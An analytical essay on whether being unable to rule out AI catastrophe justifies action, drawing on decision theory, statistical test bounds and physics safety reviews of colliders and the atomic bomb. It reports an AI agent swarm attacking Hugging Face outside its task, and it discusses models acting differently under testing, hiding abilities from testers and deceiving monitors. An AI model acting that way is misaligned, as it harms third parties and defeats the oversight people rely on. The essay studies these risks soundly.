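# Is the inability to rule out AI catastrophe a sound basis for action?

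## The argument and the objections to it

Some of the people who build advanced AI believe it could one day kill most people or take lasting control from humanity. Nobody has shown that this will happen or that it cannot. Many who want action on AI argue that, because the harm would be enormous, being unable to rule out a catastrophe is reason enough for governments and companies to guard against it now.

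An AI catastrophe is harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Saying that one cannot be ruled out means that the available evidence does not exclude it. This does not specify a probability, which could be one in three or one in a billion.

The dispute predates current AI systems. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describes a 2009 panel of AI researchers that considered whether machines might escape human control and was sceptical overall. By 2023 opinion had shifted enough that hundreds of scientists and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without giving a probability or proposing any specific measure.

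### What advocates and critics have said

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific review of AI safety, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. His essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* starts from the claim that science cannot rule out machines that match or exceed human experts at nearly every cognitive task. He adds that nobody knows how to make such machines behave as their developers intend, and that a machine might acquire a goal of preserving itself, if only because someone gave it one. With stakes this high, he concludes, society should demand very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about. Bengio applies the words "cannot be ruled out" to the machines, and he gives reasons for the further steps that lead from them to catastrophe.

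In September 2026 the argument reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the same company, put the risk at more than 10 percent over the next ten years, according to Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. His estimate is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody can rule out catastrophe.

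Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He points out that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could seize much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall short of mass death or extinction, but he expects the scale of harm to keep rising if capabilities grow and safeguards do not.

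Some critics dismissed the warnings bluntly. President Trump called them a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), and his adviser David Sacks spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed to rule out the end of the world, but only for 2030, when he put the chance at "0%" (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, dismissed the scenarios as science fiction in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), and added that they help AI companies recruit.

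Much of this exchange concerns motives. Sceptics note that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public and that frightening claims make their products look powerful. On the other side, Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Bengio suspects that many of those who want to speed up are protecting their profits. Such interests are a good reason to check what people say, but they do not affect how likely a catastrophe is.

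### The argument in premises

Stripped of its speakers, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out.
2. Its harm would be vast or irreversible.
3. Some measure would lower the risk.
4. The cost of that measure is acceptable.

Therefore governments or companies should take the measure.

Public debate focuses on the first two premises, which describe the danger. The other two describe a remedy, and a person can fully accept the danger and still reject the remedy. Amodei did so in 2023, disputing the third premise when an open letter proposed a pause. He thought the idea made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. By 2026 he had changed his mind. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models,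 so a well-used delay of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

The word "acceptable" in the fourth premise implies a comparison. Whether a cost is acceptable depends on what the money or the delay achieves, and that depends on how likely the harm is in the first place.

### Credence, expected value and expected loss

Decision theorists make this comparison using credences and expected values. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain and no rain equally likely. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The expected loss from a bad result is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

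Take a house that would cost $300,000 to rebuild, whose owner has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that it will burn down this year. The owner's expected loss is

0.001 × $300,000 = $300.

Suppose an insurer charges $450 a year to cover a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $300,000. Judged by expected money alone, the owner should decline, since the policy costs $150 more than the expected loss of $300. Most owners buy it anyway, and they need not be making a mistake. Losing $300,000 could ruin a family, and ruin may be far more than a thousand times as bad as losing $300. An expected-value calculation can account for this if it includes how much each outcome matters to the owner, not only the dollars.

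A smoke alarm is closer to the AI case than insurance is, because insurance can't compensate anyone after an extinction. Spending is useful only if it makes the event less likely. If an alarm costs $20 a year and halves the chance of losing the house, it cuts the expected annual loss from $300 to $150. If the chance of fire were 1 in 100,000, the same alarm would save $1.50 a year and would no longer pay for itself in money.

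The first premise of the AI argument is only that the chance of catastrophe is not zero, or at least that nobody has shown it to be zero. In the house example, this would be like knowing that houses can burn without knowing how often they do. An insurer can get the frequency from its records of past fires, but nobody has records of past AI catastrophes, so any number comes from judgement. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He compares the figure to economists' long-range forecasts, which deserve some trust, and says that it is not enough on its own to base policy on.

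### Where the objections strike

Critics have attacked nearly every part of the argument. Yampolskiy, who opposes the sceptics and likens some of them to climate deniers, sorted more than thirty objections into six groups. The largest group is technical and includes the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that people can always switch the machine off, and that a program without a body can do no harm. Critics who make these claims reject the first premise, because they believe the evidence does rule out a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker recently raised an objection with a similar aim. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as arguing that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he does not need a theory of intelligence, only the trend that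 each generation of models is more capable than the last, which he says will at some point take them past human beings.

Four other objections can grant that the evidence leaves the question open.

**Ignorance is not evidence.** The lack of a disproof does not show that a catastrophe is coming, so the first premise is not a forecast. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a related objection, which Häggström (2026) quotes and disputes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people, so the claim that this is likely by 2030 is "completely baseless". Häggström replies that her reasoning proves too much, because nobody can describe any invention in full before someone has made it. Her objection is also to a claim about likelihood, which the first premise does not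 make.

**The probability is made up.** Without a credible number, nobody can establish the fourth premise, that a measure is worth its cost. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing in Canberra, said in a report carried by Gulf News that percentages for doom are "absolutely unscientific". He still wants governments to regulate AI, so he evidently thinks a case for action can be made without them.

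**Precaution also does harm.** This is another objection to the fourth premise, and sometimes to the third. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a ban on systems that could design a deadly virus would also block systems that could design a vaccine against it, so holding AI back might leave humanity more exposed. Amodei advocates slowing down but feels the force of this objection more than most, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Others count a Chinese lead in AI among the harms. Bengio answers that a longer life is worth little if it comes with a real risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to find the cure for cancer a bit later.

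One objection challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion because it lets tiny probabilities dictate action. If a harm is large enough, even a minute chance of it yields an expected loss that outweighs the burden of any precaution, so the same reasoning would justify absurd precautions against almost anything (the extreme case is known as Pascal's mugging). Bengio replies that 5 percent is not a tiny chance and that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, because AI could do unacceptable harm well short of extinction. His reply relies on the survey figure, so anyone who thinks that figure is invented will not accept it.

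### Which action?

"The measure" in the third and fourth premises can mean very different things. The main candidates appear below, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Measure | What it involves | Main cost | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Work on how to control AI systems and how to detect danger | Money and scarce specialists | Easily: funders stop paying |
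| Monitoring | Outsiders watch how companies build and use their models | Staff time, exposure of trade secrets | Easily: companies end the access |
| Testing | Evaluators look for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release | Fees and delay | Fairly easily |
| Disclosure | Companies publish risk assessments and report incidents | Legal work, some loss of secrecy | Future reports can stop, but published facts stay public |
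| Licensing | A regulator must approve a model before its release | Longer delays, products that never appear | With difficulty: it takes a change in the law |
| Pause | Developers stop training some or all new models for a time | Benefits arrive late, rivals may catch up | Work can resume, but lost time does not return |
| Ban | States forbid a type of AI altogether | Benefits forgone, enforcement in every country | With great difficulty if a treaty imposes it |

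The order is rough, because a two-week pause at one company is less burdensome than a strict licensing system, and a test that regularly blocks releases amounts to a licence. Amodei's "pacing" also falls between the rows. He means that training should continue, but development should leave companies enough time to secure their models and outside evaluators enough time to check them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the same distinction in The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, saying that pacing does not mean stopping, but that AI should advance more slowly than it otherwise could.

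The two camps overlap within this range. The essay in Persuasion mocks the fear of a machine uprising, but it supports having independent experts monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. It rejects an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Even Trump, in ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*, conceded that "we have to be careful", but objected that this was no reason to stop an industry. On the other side, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for laws on risk assessment, auditing and the speed of development, but calls a halt or a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also grants that no choice can reduce the risk to exactly zero. If so, some catastrophe will remain impossible to rule out however careful developers are, and they could never use the first premise alone to decide when they have done enough.

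Huang told CBS News that existing laws on product liability and unauthorized entry are enough. These laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which makes them a weak answer to a catastrophe that nobody would survive, though a reasonable one to a break-in like the attack on Hugging Face.

Both a pause and a failure to act can cause permanent losses. Advocates give great weight to the permanence of extinction, but a patient who dies waiting for a delayed treatment is also beyond help, and a country that loses its lead during a pause may not regain it. Waiting to act is also risky because, as Bengio points out, laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place and nobody knows when the most dangerous systems will arrive. He takes this as a reason to start on the slow measures early. A government that followed his advice could fund research and draft a licensing law this year without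 deciding whether it would ever order a pause. Before ordering one, it would have to ask again how much the risk would fall and what would be lost.

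## What it takes to rule out a catastrophe

To refute the first premise, a critic would have to rule out an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about what that would take. They use "cannot be ruled out" for at least four different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Four claims in one phrase

The weakest claim that a catastrophe is possible is that it is logically possible, meaning that the idea of it contains no contradiction. A married bachelor is logically impossible, but a pencil that destroys the world when dropped is logically possible because its description doesn't contradict itself. Almost any disaster we can describe is logically possible, including disasters that call for opposite precautions, so logical possibility is no reason to guard against any of them.

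A more useful notion is epistemic possibility. An event is epistemically possible for a group of people if nothing they know excludes it, which is roughly what "we cannot rule it out" means in public debate. Ian Hacking found a problem with this definition in *Possibility* (1967). In his example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody aboard knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would have shown that the wreck lay some thirty miles to the south. Hacking thought the mate was wrong, and proposed that something is possible only if it is also true that no practicable investigation would show it to be false. Keith DeRose, in *Epistemic Possibilities* (1991), held that context determines whose knowledge counts and which ways of finding out are relevant. On either view, "we cannot rule it out" is a stronger claim than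 "we have not ruled it out", and a minister who has never asked anyone to study a danger can justifiably make only the weaker claim.

Gregor Betz, a philosopher who has written about climate forecasts, wants a possibility to be examined more closely before it counts. He writes about possibilistic prediction, which concerns what could happen, regardless of how likely it is. He distinguishes scenarios that scientists have shown to be consistent with their knowledge from those that nobody has yet shown to be inconsistent with it. To place a scenario in the first group, someone has to spell it out and check it against what is known.

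Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, similarly proposes that a danger should count only once it passes a "plausibility threshold". He gives the example of a German chemist who sued in 2008 to stop the European physics laboratory CERN from starting its Large Hadron Collider, because it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists called this extremely unlikely, but none called it utterly impossible. Leben thinks that AI may pass the threshold even though the black hole does not. He gives no number for the threshold. A worked-out scenario of Betz's kind would at least give people something to argue about when they disagree over what is plausible.

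The last claim is that nobody has shown the probability of catastrophe to be below a stated numerical bound, such as one in a million. An engineer can refute it with evidence that the probability is below that bound, and a government can compare the bound with the risk it is willing to accept.

These claims support different amounts of action. If a catastrophe is possible for all we know, that is a reason to investigate, but hardly a reason to halt an industry. A worked-out scenario shows what to guard against and where someone might interrupt the chain of events. The lack of an upper bound on the risk shows how much safety evidence is still missing. All of these claims could hold even if the true risk were zero.

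### How much a clean test record excludes

Testing is the obvious way to obtain a bound. Suppose every trial of a system has the same probability p of failing, and no trial affects another. The probability that n trials all succeed is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen n trials without a failure can reject any failure rate p that would have made such a run improbable. Testers commonly set the threshold at 5 percent, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. The solution is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For small p it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

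Three hundred clean trials therefore exclude only risks above 1 percent. A system that fails once in 500 uses would still have a 55 percent chance of passing all 300. Excluding risks above one in a million takes three million clean trials, and even that is a bound for each use. If people use a system ten million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures a day. (How far a clean run should lower anyone's credence also depends on what they believed beforehand.)

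The formula assumes independent trials, but trials of AI systems often are not independent. Every copy of a model has the same learned parameters, so all copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose testers run 300 trials by repeating ten scenarios thirty times each, and the model behaves the same way at every repetition. They effectively have only ten trials, so the upper bound is about 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Agents that act together, like the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, are also closer to one trial than to many.

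The trials may also differ from real use. Testers choose situations they can think of, while users and attackers will find others. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If a dangerous behaviour appears only when the model has access to something the testers withheld, more trials under the same conditions will not reveal it. Testers also cannot stage the catastrophe itself, so they look for warning signs such as deception or attempts to escape controls. If they find none, they still need a separate argument to show that the model is not dangerous.

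Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment could destroy the world, and they could not run trials either. They relied on well-tested theory and, for colliders, also on a very long natural record.

### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the globe. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

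They compared the energy that fusion would release in a region of hot air with the energy that the region would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. When they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, and they made assumptions they considered extravagant about how readily nitrogen reacts. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. In a larger heated volume, light would carry off additional energy from the electrons, providing another margin of safety.

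In their summary, the three physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that by the last page they allowed a "distant probability" that air could burn in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The two statements are easier to reconcile given that the calculation ruled out the fire they had described but could not rule out one that nobody had thought of.

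The report gives no probability of catastrophe, but a figure appeared in the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would yield such a number, so he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe thought the analysis was definitive and gave no basis for any probability, because the conditions needed for a catastrophe could not plausibly arise.

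Later physicists strengthened the case by asking what it would take to start the fire. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times their actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of some twenty million megatons. This result is more reassuring than a failure to find a danger because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones.

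### What cosmic rays have already tried

A similar worry arose around 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter in *Scientific American* and a newspaper story about a machine that could destroy the Earth had alarmed the public. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three mechanisms: a black hole that swallows the planet, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a "strangelet".

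A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, particles absent from ordinary atoms. A dangerous one would absorb and convert the nuclei around it until the whole Earth had become strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for such a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to pose a danger, the collider would have to be able to make one, and the lump would have to carry a negative charge, because a positive one would repel nuclei. They gave theoretical reasons to doubt every condition, and they regarded this criticism of a worked-out scenario as the core of their case.

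They also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been striking other matter at enormous energies for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has triggered a collapse of empty space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger a collapse. The reasoning is the same as with clean trials, but n is far larger than any testing programme could reach.

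The risk from strangelets is harder to bound in this way. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies matching those of an older, weaker accelerator, without destroying the Moon. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm, whereas one made by two colliding beams could be nearly at rest. A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, instead considered collisions in open space, where some strangelets would be slow enough to drift into newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. This argument also has a gap, since a strangelet that decayed after a short time would never reach a star but might still last long enough to do damage on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that someone prepared to make "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions"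 could escape every limit.

CERN commissioned a safety review before it switched on the LHC. The resulting paper, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. Counting all the stars in the visible universe raises the total to about 10³¹ programmes.

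Microscopic black holes raised the problem of speed again, because a fast one with no electric charge could fly straight through the Earth. Ellis and colleagues gave a series of arguments, each covering the case where the one before it failed. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make black holes at all. If extra dimensions of space made them possible, they should evaporate at once through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but no experiment had directly observed. Any that did not evaporate should carry a charge, and cosmic rays would then have left billions of them stuck inside the Earth and the Sun without any visible effect. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them and been destroyed long ago, yet astronomers can see such stars. The only remaining cases were black holes that grew too slowly to matter for billions of years.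 The group found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

### Bounds that were too weak

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the theoretical arguments against a catastrophe at RHIC were good, and that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. But he objected that several physicists had presented the cosmic-ray bounds on the risk as sufficient reassurance by themselves, when those bounds were not nearly low enough.

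In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive. The table applies his method to the main strangelet bounds for ten years of running RHIC.

| Evidence | Assumptions about strangelets | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon has survived | Favourable | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
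| The Moon has survived | Intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon has survived | Most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Stars rarely explode | Main estimate, rapid destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Kent argued that a risk with an expected toll of 120 is at least as bad, since most people would rather avoid a gamble on everyone's life. De Rújula thought it "absurd" to calculate a toll by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. But he and his colleagues had also written that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which was plainly wrong. Fifty million ten-year runs, each with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, would be expected to destroy the Earth once.

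The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar slip, saying that bounds as weak as one in ten thousand left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed such remarks, tightened the calculation and declined to judge what risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiment based partly on the original version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

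In a note added in 2015, he explained that the Moon's survival rules out little. The reviewers had, in effect, set each bound at the level where one dangerous strangelet would be expected over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would still have a 37 percent chance of surviving at that level, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. For 95 percent confidence, the bound would have to be about three times higher, for the same reason that n trials without a failure give a bound of 3/n and not 1/n.

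Each of these figures for expected deaths is the largest that one piece of evidence allows, and Kent warned against reading such a bound as an estimate. But he thought that anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the true risk equals it. He reckoned, by comparison with British rules on radioactive waste, that an acceptable risk of killing everyone would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

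More than two decades after the episode, Kent (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that the size of a harm matters as well as its probability. He thinks the old reassurances would meet much stronger opposition today. But he adds that before those who raise the alarm let a product of probability and harm sway them, they need a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the harm, and a survey of other dangers that might score as high. This matters for the argument about AI, because someone who says only that a catastrophe cannot be ruled out has denied that there is a reassuring upper bound on its probability, and still needs separate evidence for a lower bound.

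### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

No physicist published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's review, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a figure is hard to trust because the chance of human error in the reasoning behind it is far higher.

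Three researchers at Oxford worked out what follows. A safety report, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about one in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the reported figure. In their own example, Ord and colleagues used 1 in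 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, and arrived at just over one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic assumption. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the best ones get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a slip in arithmetic can kill. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars has about thirty steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of failing.

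An argument can be flawed in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age as 20 to 40 million years when nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The physicist Frank Wilczek explained why accelerators of the day could not produce black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

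The evidence from nature has also had problems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, noted that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. People who had just been lucky would also see a surviving Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as proof that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety argument. But Kent argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction itself contains a fundamental error, because when the Earth formed is not evidence of how often planets are destroyed.

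Critics of this approach can fairly reply that a bad argument may have a true conclusion. The whole correction depends on P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In their illustration, if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and only one such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the risk given a flaw must still be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Jaffe and colleagues would have answered that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray evidence do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. That seems right, and the risk given a flaw could be far below 0.15 percent, because a catastrophe would require several separate pieces of well-supported physics to fail at once. But this is a further argument for safety, and someone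 has to make it and check it.

Two other objections are less troubling. The first is that additional uncertainty could in principle lower a risk as well as raise it. But when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. The second is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses from dropping it and not dropping it therefore cancel.

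They also show how to reduce the doubt. Adding a second argument that does not depend on the first makes it less likely that both fail, and they praise CERN's layered case about black holes for doing this. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent proposes that one team make the case for safety and another try to break it. He observes that scientists can ignore a 1 percent possibility in ordinary research, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when everyone's life is at stake.

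### What AI has in place of physics

At Los Alamos, Konopinski and his colleagues could use nuclear physics to calculate energy gains and losses at temperatures that no one had ever produced. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating, from how a model was trained, what it will do in a situation that nobody has tested, so they find out mostly by running the model.

Earlier AI systems have not caused deaths on a catastrophic scale, but their record is much weaker evidence of safety than cosmic rays provide for the LHC. Cosmic rays reassure physicists because many of their collisions were more violent than any the LHC can produce. Past AI models, however, were mostly weaker than the next ones will be. Using their record to predict the safety of systems with greater abilities and wider access to the world is like judging the LHC by the safety of a smaller collider.

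Some critics believe they have an argument that rules out AI catastrophe, such as an argument that superintelligence is impossible. The formula of Ord and colleagues applies to them. Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, and would give AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance if it were not. That critic's overall credence in catastrophe should be at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. The 5 percent is an illustrative figure from the survey that Bengio cites, and a critic may prefer a smaller one. But anyone who claims the risk is zero must be certain that the argument is sound, or certain that AI would not cause a catastrophe even if the argument failed.

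The same formula is of little use to someone who already thinks the risk is 10 percent. A small chance of error hardly changes that estimate, and a large chance could lower it as easily as raise it. The method was designed for claims that a risk is extremely small, so in AI it will matter most when a company puts the risk from a model at one in a million.

Where theory and a historical record are both lacking, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends relying on expert judgement by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and risk managers often have to derive rough probabilities from what experts tell them. On this view, the case of AI differs in degree. The difference is considerable, though, because the shuttle's engineers had found damage to the suspect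 seals after earlier flights. Kent has also moved from bounds to judgement. When he turns to AI in his 2026 essay, he gives his own credences, such as 1 percent that a discovery beyond quantum theory will make computing much more powerful in the medium term, and he warns that most of his argument needs further scrutiny.

Developers can still exclude particular scenarios for particular models. If a catastrophe requires a model to copy itself to outside computers, and the model fails at every basic step even with expert help, developers have good grounds for setting that scenario aside for now. They can also add layers to their case, as CERN did, by arguing that the model lacks the ability, that the controls would stop it if it had the ability, and that people would notice in time if the controls failed. Three layers that each fail once in a hundred cases would all fail together once in a million,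 if their failures are independent. Even in the collider case, Kent doubted that the theory and the cosmic-ray evidence were independent, since a mistake in the theory could also lead physicists to misread the evidence. With AI, the layers have an obvious common cause of failure, because a model able to hide an ability from its testers may also be able to deceive the people who monitor it. In the worst case, all three layers would fail together about once in a hundred cases.

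## Is it an argument from ignorance?

Critics of the case for action on AI often accuse its advocates of inferring that advanced AI will probably be a disaster from the fact that nobody has shown it will be safe. Logicians call such an inference an argument from ignorance. The name goes back to John Locke, and textbooks still list the argument among the standard fallacies.

A person argues from ignorance by inferring that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Each side in the debate about AI can commit one form of this fallacy.

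| Form | Everyday example | Version about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not disproved, so true | Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't | Nobody has ruled out a catastrophe, so one is likely |
| Not proved, so false | A new virus does not spread between people, because no study has shown that it does | Nobody has proved that a catastrophe will happen, so AI is safe |

*Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995), a book on when such reasoning is respectable, uses the 1692 Salem witch trials as one of its main cases. Witnesses testified that the spirit of an accused person had attacked them. An alibi was no defence, because the spirit could be in one place while the body was in another. The accused could not disprove the charge, and the court hanged nineteen people.

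The virus in the table is the coronavirus of early 2020. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that doctors found no study in the literature of whether it spread between people and told the public there was "no evidence" that it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had found uncertainty reassuring in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would lead to. He thinks AI is just as unpredictable and recommends "radical agnosticism", which for him means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

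Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that the situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He looks for a better argument behind it and tests the candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

One possible comparison is with past inventions. Humanity has survived every major one so far, which would put the chance that the next one kills everyone close to zero. But Alexander can instead count the times a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, which would put the chance close to 100 percent. That comparison is crude, since some human species lived side by side for a long time and nobody knows exactly why each of them vanished. Still, someone who prefers the first comparison has to explain why AI is more like the printing press than like a new species, which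 they can't do by appealing to agnosticism.

Counting scenarios is another candidate, but it does not show how likely each one is. Extinction could be only one of perhaps a hundred ways AI could turn out without its chance being about 1 percent. The aliens, likewise, might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they might have died long ago. If counting worked, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more harmless explanations for it.

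Alexander then makes a similar mistake. He claims that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and illustrates this with a question containing two made-up words, "are bloxors greeblic?" But this divides the possibilities into two equal parts, just as the argument he rejects divides them into a hundred. Someone equally ignorant about whether bloxors are greeblic, snorful or plimsy could just as well give each answer a probability of one third. Total ignorance does not justify 50 percent any more than it justifies 1 percent. Alexander does not rely on total ignorance for his own credence in extinction from AI, which was 33 percent and came, he says, from long thought.

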